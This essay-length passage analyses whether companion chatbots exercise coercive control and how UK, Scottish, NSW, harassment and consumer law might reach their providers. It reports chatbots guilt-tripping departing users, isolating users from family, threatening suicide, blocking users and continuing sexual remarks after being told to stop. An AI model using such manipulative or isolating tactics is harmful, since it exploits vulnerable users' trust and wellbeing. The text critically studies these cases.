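The claim that users end up subordinated has the least support. When Nguyen and colleagues looked for harm in 114 conversations, they found a loss of autonomy in two and dependency in six. One woman's chatbot, Gackt, repeatedly blamed her troubles with her boyfriend on her own emotional patterns, and she kept going back to it for advice. She also told it that she didn't need rescuing. Her protest is weak evidence against subordination, because abused partners argue back too, but nothing suggests that she arranged her life around what Gackt would tolerate.

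Transcripts show only part of a person's life, so the true figures could be higher. A chatbot can also do serious harm without subordinating anyone. ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from confiding in his family when doing so might have saved him, although it did not control his life.

### Demands and threats

Mary Ann Dutton and Lisa Goodman developed a more exact model of coercion in relationships. (This is not the Dutton of traumatic bonding theory.) *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence* (Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt, 2005) defines coercion as a credible threat to punish someone for not complying. The coercive partner makes a demand, threatens a consequence, watches whether the other person obeys, and carries out the threat if she doesn't. Withholding something she wants counts as punishment.

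They turned the model into a questionnaire and gave it to 757 adults in and around Washington and Boston. People who reported more coercion also reported more fear and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers accounted for physical, sexual and psychological abuse. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that conditional threats do harm beyond that of the abuse that accompanies them.

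Most companion chatbots only ask the user to send another message, but some make demands like those the questionnaire covers, which concern clothes, time with friends and leaving the relationship. A Character.AI companion in Chen and Hiniker's study told a user to change her dress, and the character imitating Daenerys Targaryen told Sewell Setzer to stay loyal.

Threats are rarer. The questionnaire lists suicide and leaving the relationship as possible threats, so the companion that said it would kill itself if the user left made a threat in this sense. It is less clear whether the threat was credible. The user knew the companion wasn't real, and she explained her fear partly by saying that suicide is a triggering subject. She may have been frightened by the topic without believing that anyone would die. A threat to withdraw affection is easier to believe because a chatbot can carry it out.

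The comparison with coercive control is weakest on surveillance. Dutton and colleagues consider surveillance, or at least the appearance of it, essential because a threat has little force if the person can disobey unnoticed. The jealous companion that sent notifications asking "where are you?" had no evident way to check the answer. The provider may keep a record of everything a user types, but nobody has shown a companion using such records to check whether users obey.

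The clearest case of a chatbot actually imposing a consequence is the BIMOBIMO companion that blocked a user during arguments until she won him back. The companion withheld something she wanted, but she doesn't say whether she had refused a demand.

These cases come from different relationships, and no single published case clearly combines a demand, a threat, surveillance and a punishment. Much of what companions do is what Dutton and colleagues call "setting the stage" for coercion, which includes encouraging attachment, exploiting vulnerabilities and wearing down resistance. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that accuses Replika of overwhelming new users with declarations of love and need. In an abusive relationship, such declarations would make later threats more effective. If no threats follow, the user is attached and perhaps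 exploited, but not coerced in this sense.

### Intent, fear and the delete button

An abusive man wants his partner to obey him, whereas a language model may have no wants and its provider wants a renewed subscription. Dutton and colleagues asked whether behaviour can be coercively controlling without intent but did not settle the question. In a forthcoming article, *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) add that a chatbot's human-like qualities often come from language itself and that developers may not fully control them.

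A trapped person is no freer if nobody meant to trap her, but intent makes control more thorough. A man who notices that his partner has begun confiding in a colleague can try to end the friendship. A chatbot may discourage a user from talking to her mother one day and tell her to ring a friend the next. Training on engagement could partly replace intent, since the model would learn by trial and error which replies keep people talking. But an abuser learns what works on his partner in particular, whereas the model would learn mainly what works on users in general.

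Fear is also much less common with chatbots. CREVAWC (2022), a Canadian research centre on violence against women and children, cites figures showing that 60% of people who experience violence as part of coercive control fear for their lives, compared with 9% of people who experience other partner violence. No comparable figures exist for chatbots. According to the technology news site DIGIT, researchers in Singapore studied 35,290 excerpts from Replika conversations, and messages involving violence or harassment made up more than a third of the harmful behaviour they found. Some of these messages threatened physical harm, but others endorsed or simulated violence, and the study did not measure how frightened users were. In the Harvard experiments, the more aggressive farewells left some people angry, guilty or "creeped out", according to the Harvard Gazette.

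A chatbot also cannot hit its user. Stark considered the loss of liberty the central wrong, so the absence of violence need not rule out coercive control. But in a 1995 article quoted by Dutton and colleagues, he wrote that sporadic violence makes the strategy of control effective. A woman whose partner has hit her once may hear a threat whenever he sulks, but a chatbot's user has no memory of being hit by it. In the suicide cases, the physical danger came from what users did to themselves, so the chatbots did not contribute to it by making users afraid of punishment.

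The most obvious difference is that a user can delete the app. This weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because Dutton and colleagues distinguish force, which removes a person's choice, from coercion, which leaves the choice but attaches bad consequences to it. Deleting a companion can mean losing a confidant and months of shared history. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept going back because his companions' moving faces made them seem alive.

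Losing a companion chatbot's company by deleting it does not by itself make the chatbot coercive, since a woman who leaves a kind boyfriend loses his company too. The loss becomes coercive when the chatbot or its provider uses it as a threat. Even then, the user does not risk losing her home or her children, as a woman leaving an abuser often does.

A further objection is that users choose their companions and often write the role-play themselves, so someone who asks for a jealous boyfriend has little cause to complain when the chatbot acts jealous. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, reject the idea that users are passive. Most know that the chatbot isn't a person, and they negotiate the boundaries of the relationship, though only within what the platform allows.

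But choosing a character doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. The woman whose companion threatened suicide also told him to stop when he made sexual remarks during an imaginary dinner. He apologised, then started again. McGlynn and colleagues found nothing in OpenAI's or Replika's published safeguards that would detect a user withdrawing consent or expressing discomfort. Two people acting out a story can usually drop their roles when one of them objects, and a user's choice of story doesn't excuse a chatbot that carries on.

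### Logging off and leaving an abuser

McGlynn and colleagues write that chatbots' manipulative strategies "intensify at the point of departure". They say this mirrors the danger women face when they try to leave an abusive partner, which is when the risk of homicide and serious injury is highest.

The Harvard audit they cite cannot show that manipulation intensified when users said goodbye, because De Freitas and colleagues checked only the replies to those goodbyes for manipulation, not the earlier messages. Some of the neediest messages described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews came when nobody was leaving.

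The parallel also equates logging off with ending a relationship. Someone who says goodnight to a chatbot usually intends to come back the next day, just as a woman who says goodnight to her partner isn't leaving him. Users who try to break up with a companion or close their accounts would be a better comparison. The suicide threat fits that description, but it is only one case. A woman who has left an abuser may also have to fear him for years, whereas a user who deletes a companion need not fear that it will come to her home. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged back in to Replika after several years, her companion said it had missed her, but she was the one who had resumed contact.

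An abuser stands to lose something when a partner leaves, as does a chatbot provider when a user leaves. That can explain why both apply pressure then, but it doesn't make the dangers similar.

McGlynn and colleagues make a stronger case when they describe chatbot behaviours as "red flags" that people would recognise in a human relationship. They worry that young people who get used to possessive companions may accept the same treatment from partners. Chen and Hiniker similarly fear that companions could teach "distorted scripts" for intimacy. Neither study measured this effect, but the possibility is a reason to care about possessive chatbots even if the chatbots don't control anyone.

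### The provider, and the women the idea was for

If anyone gains from a chatbot's hold over its user, the provider does. Fraser and colleagues argue that providers increasingly control artificial intimacy on a large scale, which gives them new opportunities for "control through intimacy". The provider decides what the companion remembers, what it costs and whether it remains available. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions similar to grief, according to research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. The Bennett School of Public Policy's opinion piece concludes that developers whose AI manipulates people emotionally should face consequences that match those for emotional abuse.

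Treating the provider as the controlling party answers part of the objection about intent, because a company can have aims and can read its own logs. But its aims are narrower than those of the abusers Stark describes, who regulated how women cooked, dressed and cleaned. A company has little reason to care about any of that as long as the user keeps paying. Its power is more like a landlord's than a husband's, because it can do a great deal of damage by withdrawing what people depend on but leaves most of their lives alone.

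Some people may feel the comparison trivialises domestic abuse. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to coercive control, reports that about a quarter of women who have had a partner have experienced violence from one. It describes a hypothetical woman whose partner insists on always seeing her location. She has stopped arguing and asks an AI assistant to write the apology he expects, including a promise to keep her location on. If "coercive control" also covers a Replika message such as "You're leaving already?", the term no longer conveys how serious her situation is.

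The comparison can also obscure the gendered character of coercive control. Dutton and colleagues cite Michael Johnson's analysis of couples from the 1970s, in which husbands accounted for 97% of the cases where violence served a general pattern of control. Companion apps reverse the usual roles. Most of their users are men, often with female-presenting chatbots, according to McGlynn and colleagues, who attribute the gendered harm to a design that presents women as sexual objects who are endlessly attentive and available. This is a reasonable concern about what men learn to expect of women from these products, but it is not evidence that the chatbots subordinate the men.

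Writers can reduce both problems by speaking of coercive *tactics* when a chatbot pleads with a user or isolates them, and keeping "coercive control" for cases where someone has lost some freedom.

### Other names for the problem

Several other descriptions compete with coercive control, and each fits part of the evidence better.

De Freitas and colleagues call the manipulative farewells a conversational dark pattern. This concept requires neither an abuser nor a subordinated victim, and researchers can test for such a pattern by changing the design. The concept fits the farewells and the BIMOBIMO paywall well, but is less suited to harm that builds up over months, because studies of dark patterns tend to examine one screen or one message at a time.

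Addiction is a better description than coercive control of people who keep using a chatbot they no longer enjoy. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examines how the roles people give their companions relate to behavioural addiction. Addiction covers craving, withdrawal and relapse, which coercive control leaves out. But it tends to locate the problem in the user, and it is of little use in describing a chatbot that tells a boy not to confide in his mother. De Freitas and colleagues point out that emotional manipulation can prolong use without the reward mechanisms usually associated with addiction.

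Undue influence is a legal doctrine that lets courts undo a gift or contract when one party has abused another's trust to obtain it. It fits a lonely user who buys expensive upgrades because her companion chatbot sends messages begging for them, and it does not require fear. But it concerns particular transactions, so it offers little to a user who has lost her friends but spent no money.

For children, grooming is sometimes the most accurate word. McGlynn and colleagues describe it as a course of conduct in which an adult builds trust with a child in order to abuse or exploit them sexually. Because building trust is part of that conduct, early warmth can be part of the wrong. They apply the term to reports that Meta's chatbot initiated intimate conversations with children. It fits badly where nothing sexual happens or the user is an adult.

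Teo and colleagues propose the term "intimacy capitalism" to describe how companies make money from intimate relationships, shape them and may exploit them. They also argue that companion AI needs its own theory of harm, partly because some vulnerabilities develop during the relationship and nobody could have identified them beforehand. "Intimacy capitalism" focuses on the company, as Alegre's phrase does, without implying that users are victims of abuse. But it also covers companies whose products benefit people, so it can't by itself distinguish a harmful companion from a harmless one.

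The concept of coercive control adds to these descriptions by showing how separate tactics reinforce one another. Guilt is harder to resist when a person has nobody to ask whether it is reasonable, and isolation does more damage to someone who already depends on the party isolating her. To show this in companion chatbots, researchers would need to find the tactics working together.

### The four tactics in one relationship

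| Tactic | Documented in companion chatbots? | How common? | Effect measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Yes, in an audit and interviews | At most about one in five farewells on five apps | Yes, but only on people who had just met the chatbot; it was small |
| Isolation | Yes, in lawsuits and interviews | Unknown | No |
| Intermittent reward | Partly, in card draws and volatile characters | Unknown; most companions are steadily warm | No |
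| Dependency building | Yes, in trials, surveys and transcripts | About one in seven donated conversations shows emotional dependence | Yes; warmer chatbots modestly increased reliance |

No study has shown all four tactics working together in one relationship. The nearest case is probably the 23-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who was dating a companion on BIMOBIMO, who cast doubt on her parents and blocked her during arguments. After he praised her habit of giving up when things got hard as "a very smart thing to do", she came to trust him more and ask for his judgement more often. Her account includes isolation, something close to intermittent reward, and growing dependency. She had to work to repair the relationship, but she didn't say that he made her feel guilty or describe obeying him in the rest of her life. She thought that he "probably really did love me".

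## Coercive control offences, element by element

A man who insulted his girlfriend, told her to change her dress and threatened to kill himself if she left could be charged with a coercive control offence in several countries. A companion on Character.AI did all of this to a 21-year-old user. These offences criminalise a pattern of behaviour, and a prosecutor must prove each element. A chatbot's conduct satisfies some elements much better than others.

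Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* applies in England and Wales. The *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* created an offence that covers physical and sexual violence as well as psychological abuse. In Australia, New South Wales' *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* added section 54D to the state's Crimes Act. Section 54D applies only to conduct from 1 July 2024 onwards, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's guide for judges, *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*. The maximum prison terms are five years in England and Wales, 14 in Scotland and seven in New South Wales.

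| Element | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated or continuous | At least two occasions | Repeated or continuous |
| Behaviour | Controlling or coercive | Abusive, which includes isolating the victim or making them dependent | Violence, threats, intimidation, coercion or control |
| Effect | A serious effect that actually happened | Physical or psychological harm was likely | Fear of violence, or serious disruption of daily life, was likely |
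| Mental state | Knew, or ought to have known, of the serious effect | Intended harm or was reckless about it | Intended to coerce or control |
| Relationship | Partners, ex-partners, relatives and co-parents | Partners and ex-partners | Partners and ex-partners |
| Defence | Reasonable, and believed to be in the victim's best interests | Reasonable | Reasonable |

### Repeated conduct

A companion chatbot satisfies the repetition element more easily than most abusers do. Scottish law requires behaviour on only two occasions, and a chatbot can send a user hundreds of messages in a week.

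New South Wales has the most detailed rules for handling a pattern in court. The incidents don't have to follow closely on one another, and the court must assess the behaviours as a whole. Under a rule that section 76 lacks, a prosecutor must describe the kinds of behaviour and the period they covered, but doesn't have to give the details of each incident that a separate charge would require. A charge might say that between March and August a man belittled his girlfriend, read her messages and kept her from her sister, without giving a date for every insult.

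All three laws, though, require the defendant to have repeated the conduct towards the same person. If an app asks a thousand people "You're leaving already?" once each, there is no course of conduct. The Harvard audit found only a pattern across users. A prosecutor could use it as evidence of how a product tends to behave, but would still need one user's messages to prove that the behaviour was repeated towards her.

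### What counts as controlling or coercive

Section 76 does not define "controlling" or "coercive". The details are in guidance from the government, the College of Policing and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. The CPS's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress* gives examples of "small things" that can add up to an illegal pattern, such as telling someone how to dress or making them feel guilty for seeing family and friends. Companion chatbots have done both. McGlynn and colleagues think this part of the English offence is a good fit for chatbots that manipulate users emotionally.

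The Scottish Act is more specific. Behaviour is abusive if its purpose is to produce one of five kinds of effect, or if a reasonable person would think it likely to do so:

- making the victim dependent on the abuser, or subordinate to them
- isolating the victim from friends, relatives or other sources of support
- controlling, regulating or monitoring the victim's day-to-day activities
- depriving the victim of freedom of action, or restricting it
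- frightening, humiliating, degrading or punishing the victim.

The text of the statute therefore includes isolation and dependency building, two of the four tactics that companion chatbots might share with abusers. The Act also defines behaviour to include communicating something and deliberately failing to communicate. If J.F. had made his remarks to an adult partner who kept answering that his parents didn't sound like people who cared, a Scottish court could readily find that the answers were likely to isolate him.

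Dependency is a much broader category. A user may well come to depend on a companion chatbot that remembers her birthday and is available at three in the morning, or on a kind husband who does all the driving. Dependency alone is not enough for a conviction, because the prosecutor must also prove that harm was likely and that the defendant intended it or was reckless about it. It would also be a poor test of whether a chatbot is unlawful, since kind behaviour can create it.

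In New South Wales, abusive behaviour can include preventing someone from keeping up connections with family, friends or culture, or "otherwise" isolating them. A chatbot can't stop a user from visiting her mother, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the word "otherwise". One of the statute's other examples is making unreasonable demands about a person's autonomy and threatening consequences if they don't comply. This is close to Dutton and colleagues' model of coercion, but few published chats contain both a demand and a threat.

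Neither list includes unpredictable affection. The CPS has updated its guidance to cover love-bombing, but neither early warmth nor occasional kindness is likely to be an offence by itself. A court could still consider either when assessing the whole pattern.

### Harm done and harm likely

Under section 76, the behaviour must have had a serious effect on the victim, either by making her fear violence on at least two occasions or by causing her serious alarm or distress that has a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities. In Scotland, a prosecutor need only prove that a reasonable person would consider the behaviour likely to cause physical or psychological harm, which includes fear, alarm and distress. The Act states that the offence does not require any harm to have occurred.

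New South Wales law falls between the two. Prosecutors there do not have to prove actual harm either, but the likely effect must be about as serious as the one English law requires.

The difference matters for someone like the woman with the BIMOBIMO companion, who thought he loved her. She did not describe serious alarm or distress, so an English prosecution would probably fail even if he had been human. A Scottish court could consider what such treatment was likely to do to her, whatever she thought of it. The English test gives the least protection to victims who have come to see the relationship as the abuser does.

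It also raises the problem of causation, since the behaviour itself must cause the alarm or distress. Many users of companion chatbots are already lonely or unwell. In a case like Adam Raine's, lawyers would have to separate the distress he brought to ChatGPT from any distress it caused. A test of likely harm avoids this problem and makes better use of the available research. Kirk and colleagues' trial can show that a warmer chatbot tends to increase attachment in ordinary adults, but not what a chatbot did to one user.

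A clingy chatbot would not necessarily meet the Scottish test for psychological harm. The warmer versions in the trial made people somewhat sadder when conversations ended, and a reasonable person might not consider that harm.

McGlynn and colleagues are more confident that chatbots can meet the English requirement. They cite government guidance that lists social isolation, changes in how someone socialises, and anxiety or depression as signs of a serious effect, and write that chatbots "have been shown to have caused" all of these through coercive control. The evidence does not establish this. Lawsuits allege that chatbots isolated people, and users describe distress, but no study has measured whether a chatbot's isolating remarks cut anyone off from other people. It is safer to say that a chatbot could have an effect serious enough for section 76, and that a lawyer would have to prove it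 for each user.

### The guilty mind

England and Wales have the least demanding mental element. It is enough that the defendant knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect, even if they did not want to harm or control anyone. A defendant ought to have known whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. In Scotland the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to cause harm or was reckless about causing it, so a man who constantly demeans his partner can't escape conviction merely by saying he never meant to hurt her. In New South Wales the defendant must have intended to coerce or control.

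These tests are hard to apply to a language model. McGlynn and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to look for intention or knowledge in a machine's processes. It would also be odd to ask a jury whether a model should have known not to plead with a user.

Suppose the head of a company that runs a companion app has read complaints from distressed users, seen an audit of the app's farewells and left the design as it was. A reasonable person with that information might well know that the pleas would seriously affect some users, and continuing looks reckless. Such knowledge or recklessness is easier to prove for the whole product than for one user, because the head of the company may never have heard of that user. It's also unclear whether a company "possesses" the information in millions of stored conversations that no employee has read.

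Intent to control would be much harder to establish. A provider that wants people to renew their subscriptions intends to keep customers, as a gym does, and may have no interest in controlling what they wear or whom they see. The New South Wales test would therefore exclude most providers even if its other elements were met. The responsible minister must review the law after its first two years and consider whether recklessness should be enough, a change that would bring the state's law closer to Scotland's.

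### The relationship

Under section 76, the defendant and the victim must be "personally connected". They can be relatives, share parental responsibility for a child, or be current or former spouses, civil partners or fiancés. Only the category of "intimate personal relationship" might include a companion chatbot. McGlynn and colleagues doubt that a relationship with a chatbot can be described as personal or intimate, and suggest that it may be inappropriate to try.

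Some users would disagree, since the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed all considered their relationships romantic. In New South Wales an intimate personal relationship does not have to be sexual, so on that point a platonic companion would be no harder to include than a romantic one.

Even if a court accepted that the relationship was intimate, it would have to decide who the other party was. A user who loves her Replika is not in a relationship with Luka, Inc., the company that makes it. The offence requires one defendant who has the relationship, carries out the behaviour and can stand trial. At most, the character has the relationship, but only the company or its staff can stand trial. In Scotland, a court takes the relationship as established unless the defence challenges it in time, which a company's lawyers would certainly do.

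Parliament has changed the relationship element before. The Serious Crime Act 2015 originally covered family members and former partners only if they lived with the victim. Parliament has since dropped that condition, so a man who keeps controlling his ex-wife from another address can now commit the offence. Parliament could in theory add chatbots too, but the law would then have to treat software as someone's partner, and there would still be nobody suitable to prosecute.

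It may be better to start with why the offence requires a relationship at all. A statement published by the Oireachtas (2022), the Irish parliament, describes coercive control as an abuse of the "unique trust" found in intimate relationships. Users also place trust in companion chatbots, and a law could protect that trust without deciding whether a chatbot counts as an intimate partner.

Ireland, Northern Ireland and Queensland also have coercive control offences, each limited to domestic relationships. California and Connecticut include coercive control in their civil law, where it can support a restraining order. Both define it as a pattern of behaviour that unreasonably interferes, in purpose or effect, with a person's free will and personal liberty. Because the effect alone can be enough, a victim need not prove that the other person meant to control her. That test would suit chatbot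 cases well, but these orders are for people in a family, household or dating relationship, and an order to stay away from the victim would be of little use against a chatbot.

### Defences

In Scotland and New South Wales, it is a defence that the course of conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. In England and Wales, the defendant must also have believed that they were acting in the victim's best interests, and the defence is unavailable if the behaviour made the victim fear violence. The defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The defence protects people such as a wife who keeps the bank cards of a husband with dementia.

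Some controlling behaviour by a chatbot would be reasonable in the same way. If a user says he has taken an overdose, a chatbot that ignores his goodbyes and keeps telling him to call an ambulance is restricting him for a good reason.

Providers would probably also argue that their products comfort lonely people. There is evidence that they do, but that doesn't make every part of a product reasonable. The wellness app Flourish worked without pleading with its users, so a provider would have to explain why its own companion could not. A user's own instructions would be a better defence. Someone who asks for a jealous boyfriend and enjoys the jealousy has suffered little that the law should punish, though this argument weakens if she tells the chatbot to stop and it continues.

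The requirement of belief in English law causes the same difficulty as the requirement of a guilty mind. A chatbot may tell a user that it only wants what is best for her, but a court would need a person who actually believed that.

### Charging the company

The word "person" in an English criminal statute normally includes companies, so a provider is not automatically exempt from section 76. The New South Wales offence does exempt companies, because only an "adult" can commit it and the statute defines an adult as an individual aged 18 or over.

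Convicting a company in England has traditionally been difficult, however. McGlynn and colleagues explain that, under the *identification doctrine*, a prosecutor has to find someone who committed the crime and was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". This is easier in a small firm whose founder makes every decision than in a large one where responsibility is spread across teams. A company can also escape liability when harm results from its policies or culture rather than one senior person's acts, for example when a chatbot harms users because of how several teams trained, scripted and marketed it.

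Prosecutors also can't easily treat the chatbot as an employee whose crime counts as the company's. Criminal law occasionally holds shop owners responsible for what their staff do, but McGlynn and colleagues see obstacles to extending either form of this liability to chatbots. The first form requires the company to have delegated a legal duty to another person, and a chatbot isn't a legal person. The second requires the chatbot to have committed the offence itself, which again raises the question of whether it can have a guilty mind. They also read the wording of the offences as a sign that Parliament wanted liability to be personal.

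Their analysis covers the law up to 9 March 2026, and one part of that law has since changed. Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary, explains that section 250 of that Act came into force on 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits any offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation now commits it too. The rule applies across the United Kingdom. In *Section 250*, Hargreaves (2026) writes that the rule previously covered only certain economic crimes, and that a company can't defend itself by showing it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence.

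The new rule reaches further down a company than the old doctrine, which still applies. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that a senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages those activities. An article on Mondaq points out that the prosecution doesn't have to show that the company authorised the conduct or even knew about it.

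Suppose a head of product orders that a companion keep pleading with users although she knows it distresses them. She is probably a senior manager, and the decision is part of her job. But the company is guilty only if she has committed an offence, and she hasn't committed one under section 76 because she isn't personally connected to any of the users. The reform removes much of the difficulty of attributing crimes to companies, but section 76 still requires a personal connection. The reform should matter more for offences that require no relationship, such as harassment. McGlynn and colleagues recommend a new offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot instead of stretching section 76.

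### Ten years of enforcement

Section 76, in force since 29 December 2015, shows how hard a pattern of behaviour is to prosecute even when the defendant is human. There were only 20 prosecutions and two convictions in the financial year that ended three months later, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. From April to December 2016 there were 135 prosecutions and 30 convictions.

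Police recorded 9,053 coercive control offences in the year to March 2018 and 17,616 the year after, according to Jacques (2019) in *Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year*. The total reached 45,310 in the year to March 2024, according to Resolution's *Evolution of a concept*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suggested that the increases could reflect better recognition by the police, so they don't necessarily mean that more people were controlling their partners.

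According to CPS figures, charges rose from 198 in 2016 to 1,170 in 2019 and 4,955 in 2024, with another 3,149 in the first half of 2025. But most recorded offences never lead to a charge. Nub News, a local news site, reported that about 6% of the offences recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge, and that between 52% and 60% of those charged were convicted. Dividing the CPS total for 2024 by the 45,310 offences recorded in the year to March 2024 gives a charging rate of about 11%. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and a charge can come long after the police record the offence, but it suggests that the charging rate has improved.

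There have been even fewer convictions. In 2020 courts convicted 374 people, 364 of them men, according to Women's Aid's *Criminalisation of coercive control reaches six-year anniversary*. Official counts can miss some cases because they may list a defendant only under the most serious offence. In the CPS's main case study, a man it calls Luke was convicted of rape as well as coercive control.

The charge rate also depends on where the victim lives. West Midlands Police recorded 16,036 offences between 2022 and 2025 and brought charges or summonses in 429 of them, or 2.7%. The annual rate rose from about 1% to 4.4% over that period. In South Wales it recently reached 11.16%, according to Swansea Bay News' *Local forces top the table*. Training and decisions about what to record and pursue probably account for much of the gap, since the amount of evidence abusers leave is unlikely to differ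 that much between the two areas.

The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* found that only a small part of such behaviour comes to police attention or is recorded correctly, and that both victims and officers have trouble recognising it. Police usually arrive because of one incident, such as a fight or a broken door, and have to work out whether there is a pattern behind it, which the review says requires specialist training and resources. Software that checks a chatbot's messages one at a time also has trouble detecting a pattern, because each message may be acceptable when the whole conversation is not.

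Victims often can't see the pattern either. When Luke met Sophia, one of the two women in the CPS case study, he sent her many supportive texts a day. He later cut her off from her family, objected to her male friends and started turning up wherever she was. When she tried to leave, he threatened suicide. For a long time she thought she was being "overly dramatic", and she understood how serious it was only after she reported him and saw the list of charges. A list of behaviours can help a victim as well as a court, which is a good argument for the Scottish style of drafting.

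Even the prevalence of the offence has proved difficult to measure. The ONS publishes survey estimates of domestic abuse but not of controlling or coercive behaviour, because its questions can't capture everything the legal definition requires. If statisticians can't turn the elements of the offence into survey questions, a regulator should not expect to measure a chatbot against those elements without rewriting them first.

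### Vagueness, and victims under arrest

Before section 76 came into use, critics doubted that police and courts that already handled violent abuse badly would do better with an offence based on a course of conduct and a victim's account of her fear. The charging rates give some support to those doubts, but their steady rise since then suggests that institutions can learn.

Others worry about how much the offence covers. Solicitors Journal's *A reflection on 10 years of the offence* observes that legislators had to draft the offence broadly to capture subtle abuse, and that in many cases its main limit is the requirement of a serious effect. Scotland does not require a serious effect and relies instead on likely harm, the defendant's state of mind and a defence of reasonableness. Each of these leaves much to the court's judgement. That may be tolerable when a jury is considering one couple's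 history. But a provider has to decide in advance how its product will answer millions of people, so a standard for chatbots would need to define forbidden behaviour more precisely.

Critics also say that the justice system punishes victims. Norris (2026), in *They were victims of domestic abuse. They ended up under arrest*, reports that police arrested hundreds of domestic abuse victims for crimes they had committed under coercion or duress, and that the known cases are a small part of the total. Most of these arrests may not involve the coercive control offence itself. But an officer who looks at a single incident may see a woman who has hit her partner and miss the years in which he controlled her. New South Wales legislators required the review of section 54D to consider whether police may be misidentifying victims as perpetrators.

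A user is unlikely to be arrested for controlling her chatbot, but she may be blamed for what it says. McGlynn and colleagues found that providers' policies often treat abusive output as misuse by the user. A transcript that begins with a user asking for a possessive boyfriend may look like proof that she wanted everything that followed, so anyone judging the case would have to read on to the point where she objected.

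The biggest difference between proving a human's pattern of behaviour and proving a chatbot's is that the chatbot's conversations are available as a transcript. Many domestic abuse cases depend on what the victim is willing and able to say. The ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) counts 16,416 domestic abuse prosecutions of all kinds that ended without a conviction in the year to March 2026. Only 2,490 were acquittals, while 7,599 (46%) ended without a conviction because the victim withdrew, did not attend the trial or gave evidence that did not support the case. The CPS now encourages prosecutors to build cases that do not rest solely on the victim's testimony.

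Almost everything a user and a companion chatbot said to each other may still exist in a timestamped record that doesn't depend on a frightened person's memory. But the provider usually holds that record. Megan Garcia told the Senate that she hadn't been allowed to see her son's last messages. A law that requires proof of a pattern will do little for users unless it also gives them or a regulator access to the conversations.

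## Harassment, negligence and consumer law against providers

A user who sues a chatbot's provider for harassment need not show that she and the chatbot were a couple. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 grew out of concern about stalking, but people in England and Wales have also used it against neighbours, employers and companies. Section 1 prohibits anyone from pursuing a course of conduct that they know, or ought to know, amounts to harassment of another person. A course of conduct towards one person means conduct on at least two occasions. Words count as conduct, and harassment includes causing alarm or distress.

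Harassment under the Act is a crime as well as a civil wrong, so judges set a high threshold for it. In Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust (2006), the House of Lords distinguished conduct that is merely unattractive from conduct that is oppressive and unacceptable. A claimant who meets the threshold can recover damages for anxiety without having become ill.

### The British Gas letters

Lisa Ferguson moved her account from British Gas to another supplier in 2006. For months afterwards British Gas sent her bills she did not owe and letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit-rating agencies. Her complaints did not stop them. When she sued for harassment, British Gas asked the court to throw out the claim, arguing among other things that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them.

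In Ferguson v British Gas Trading (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed Ms Ferguson's harassment claim to go to trial but did not decide whether British Gas had harassed her. British Gas had argued that its letters were computer-generated. Lord Justice Jacob answered that people program the computer and enter information into it, and that a real person reads what it sends. Lord Justice Sedley rejected the idea that a large company cannot be responsible for the mistakes of its computerised debt-collection system.

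A chatbot provider seems to have a weak argument for distinguishing the case on the ground that nobody at the company wrote the offending sentence. Jacob reasoned that British Gas ran a system that allowed the letters to go out, and a chatbot provider likewise runs the system that produces the pleas.

The provider's better argument is that Ferguson had left British Gas and the letters came anyway, whereas a chatbot's user opens the app herself. Unprompted notifications are therefore easier to challenge than replies. In Roberts v Bank of Scotland (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £7,500 to an overdrawn customer whom the bank had called, or tried to call, 547 times. A single call would have been unremarkable. Someone who kept getting dozens of notifications a day from an app like Linky after trying to turn them off could reasonably compare herself with the bank's customer, but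 a user who welcomed them could not, because they caused her no distress. So the Act, like section 76, gives little help to people who have grown dependent on a companion and don't mind.

Harassment law also has a rule for pressure on many people, which the coercive control offences lack. In 2005, in response to animal rights campaigners who intimidated the staff of research companies, Parliament extended the Act to cover harassing two or more people in order to persuade someone to do something they have no obligation to do. Harassing each person once is enough. An app that frightened each departing user once to keep them chatting might therefore be covered. But each user must still have suffered harassment, and a single message such as "You're leaving already?" does not amount to harassment. A claimant would also have to prove that the provider intended to persuade, and could obtain an injunction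 but not damages.

### Aggressive practices and a goodbye

Under consumer law, a regulator can act against a way of treating customers without first finding one whom it distressed. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans *aggressive practices*. A practice is aggressive if it meets three conditions:

- The trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence.
- This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to.
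- As a result the consumer takes, or is likely to take, a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken.

Undue influence here means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Similar UK rules have been in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 since April 2025.

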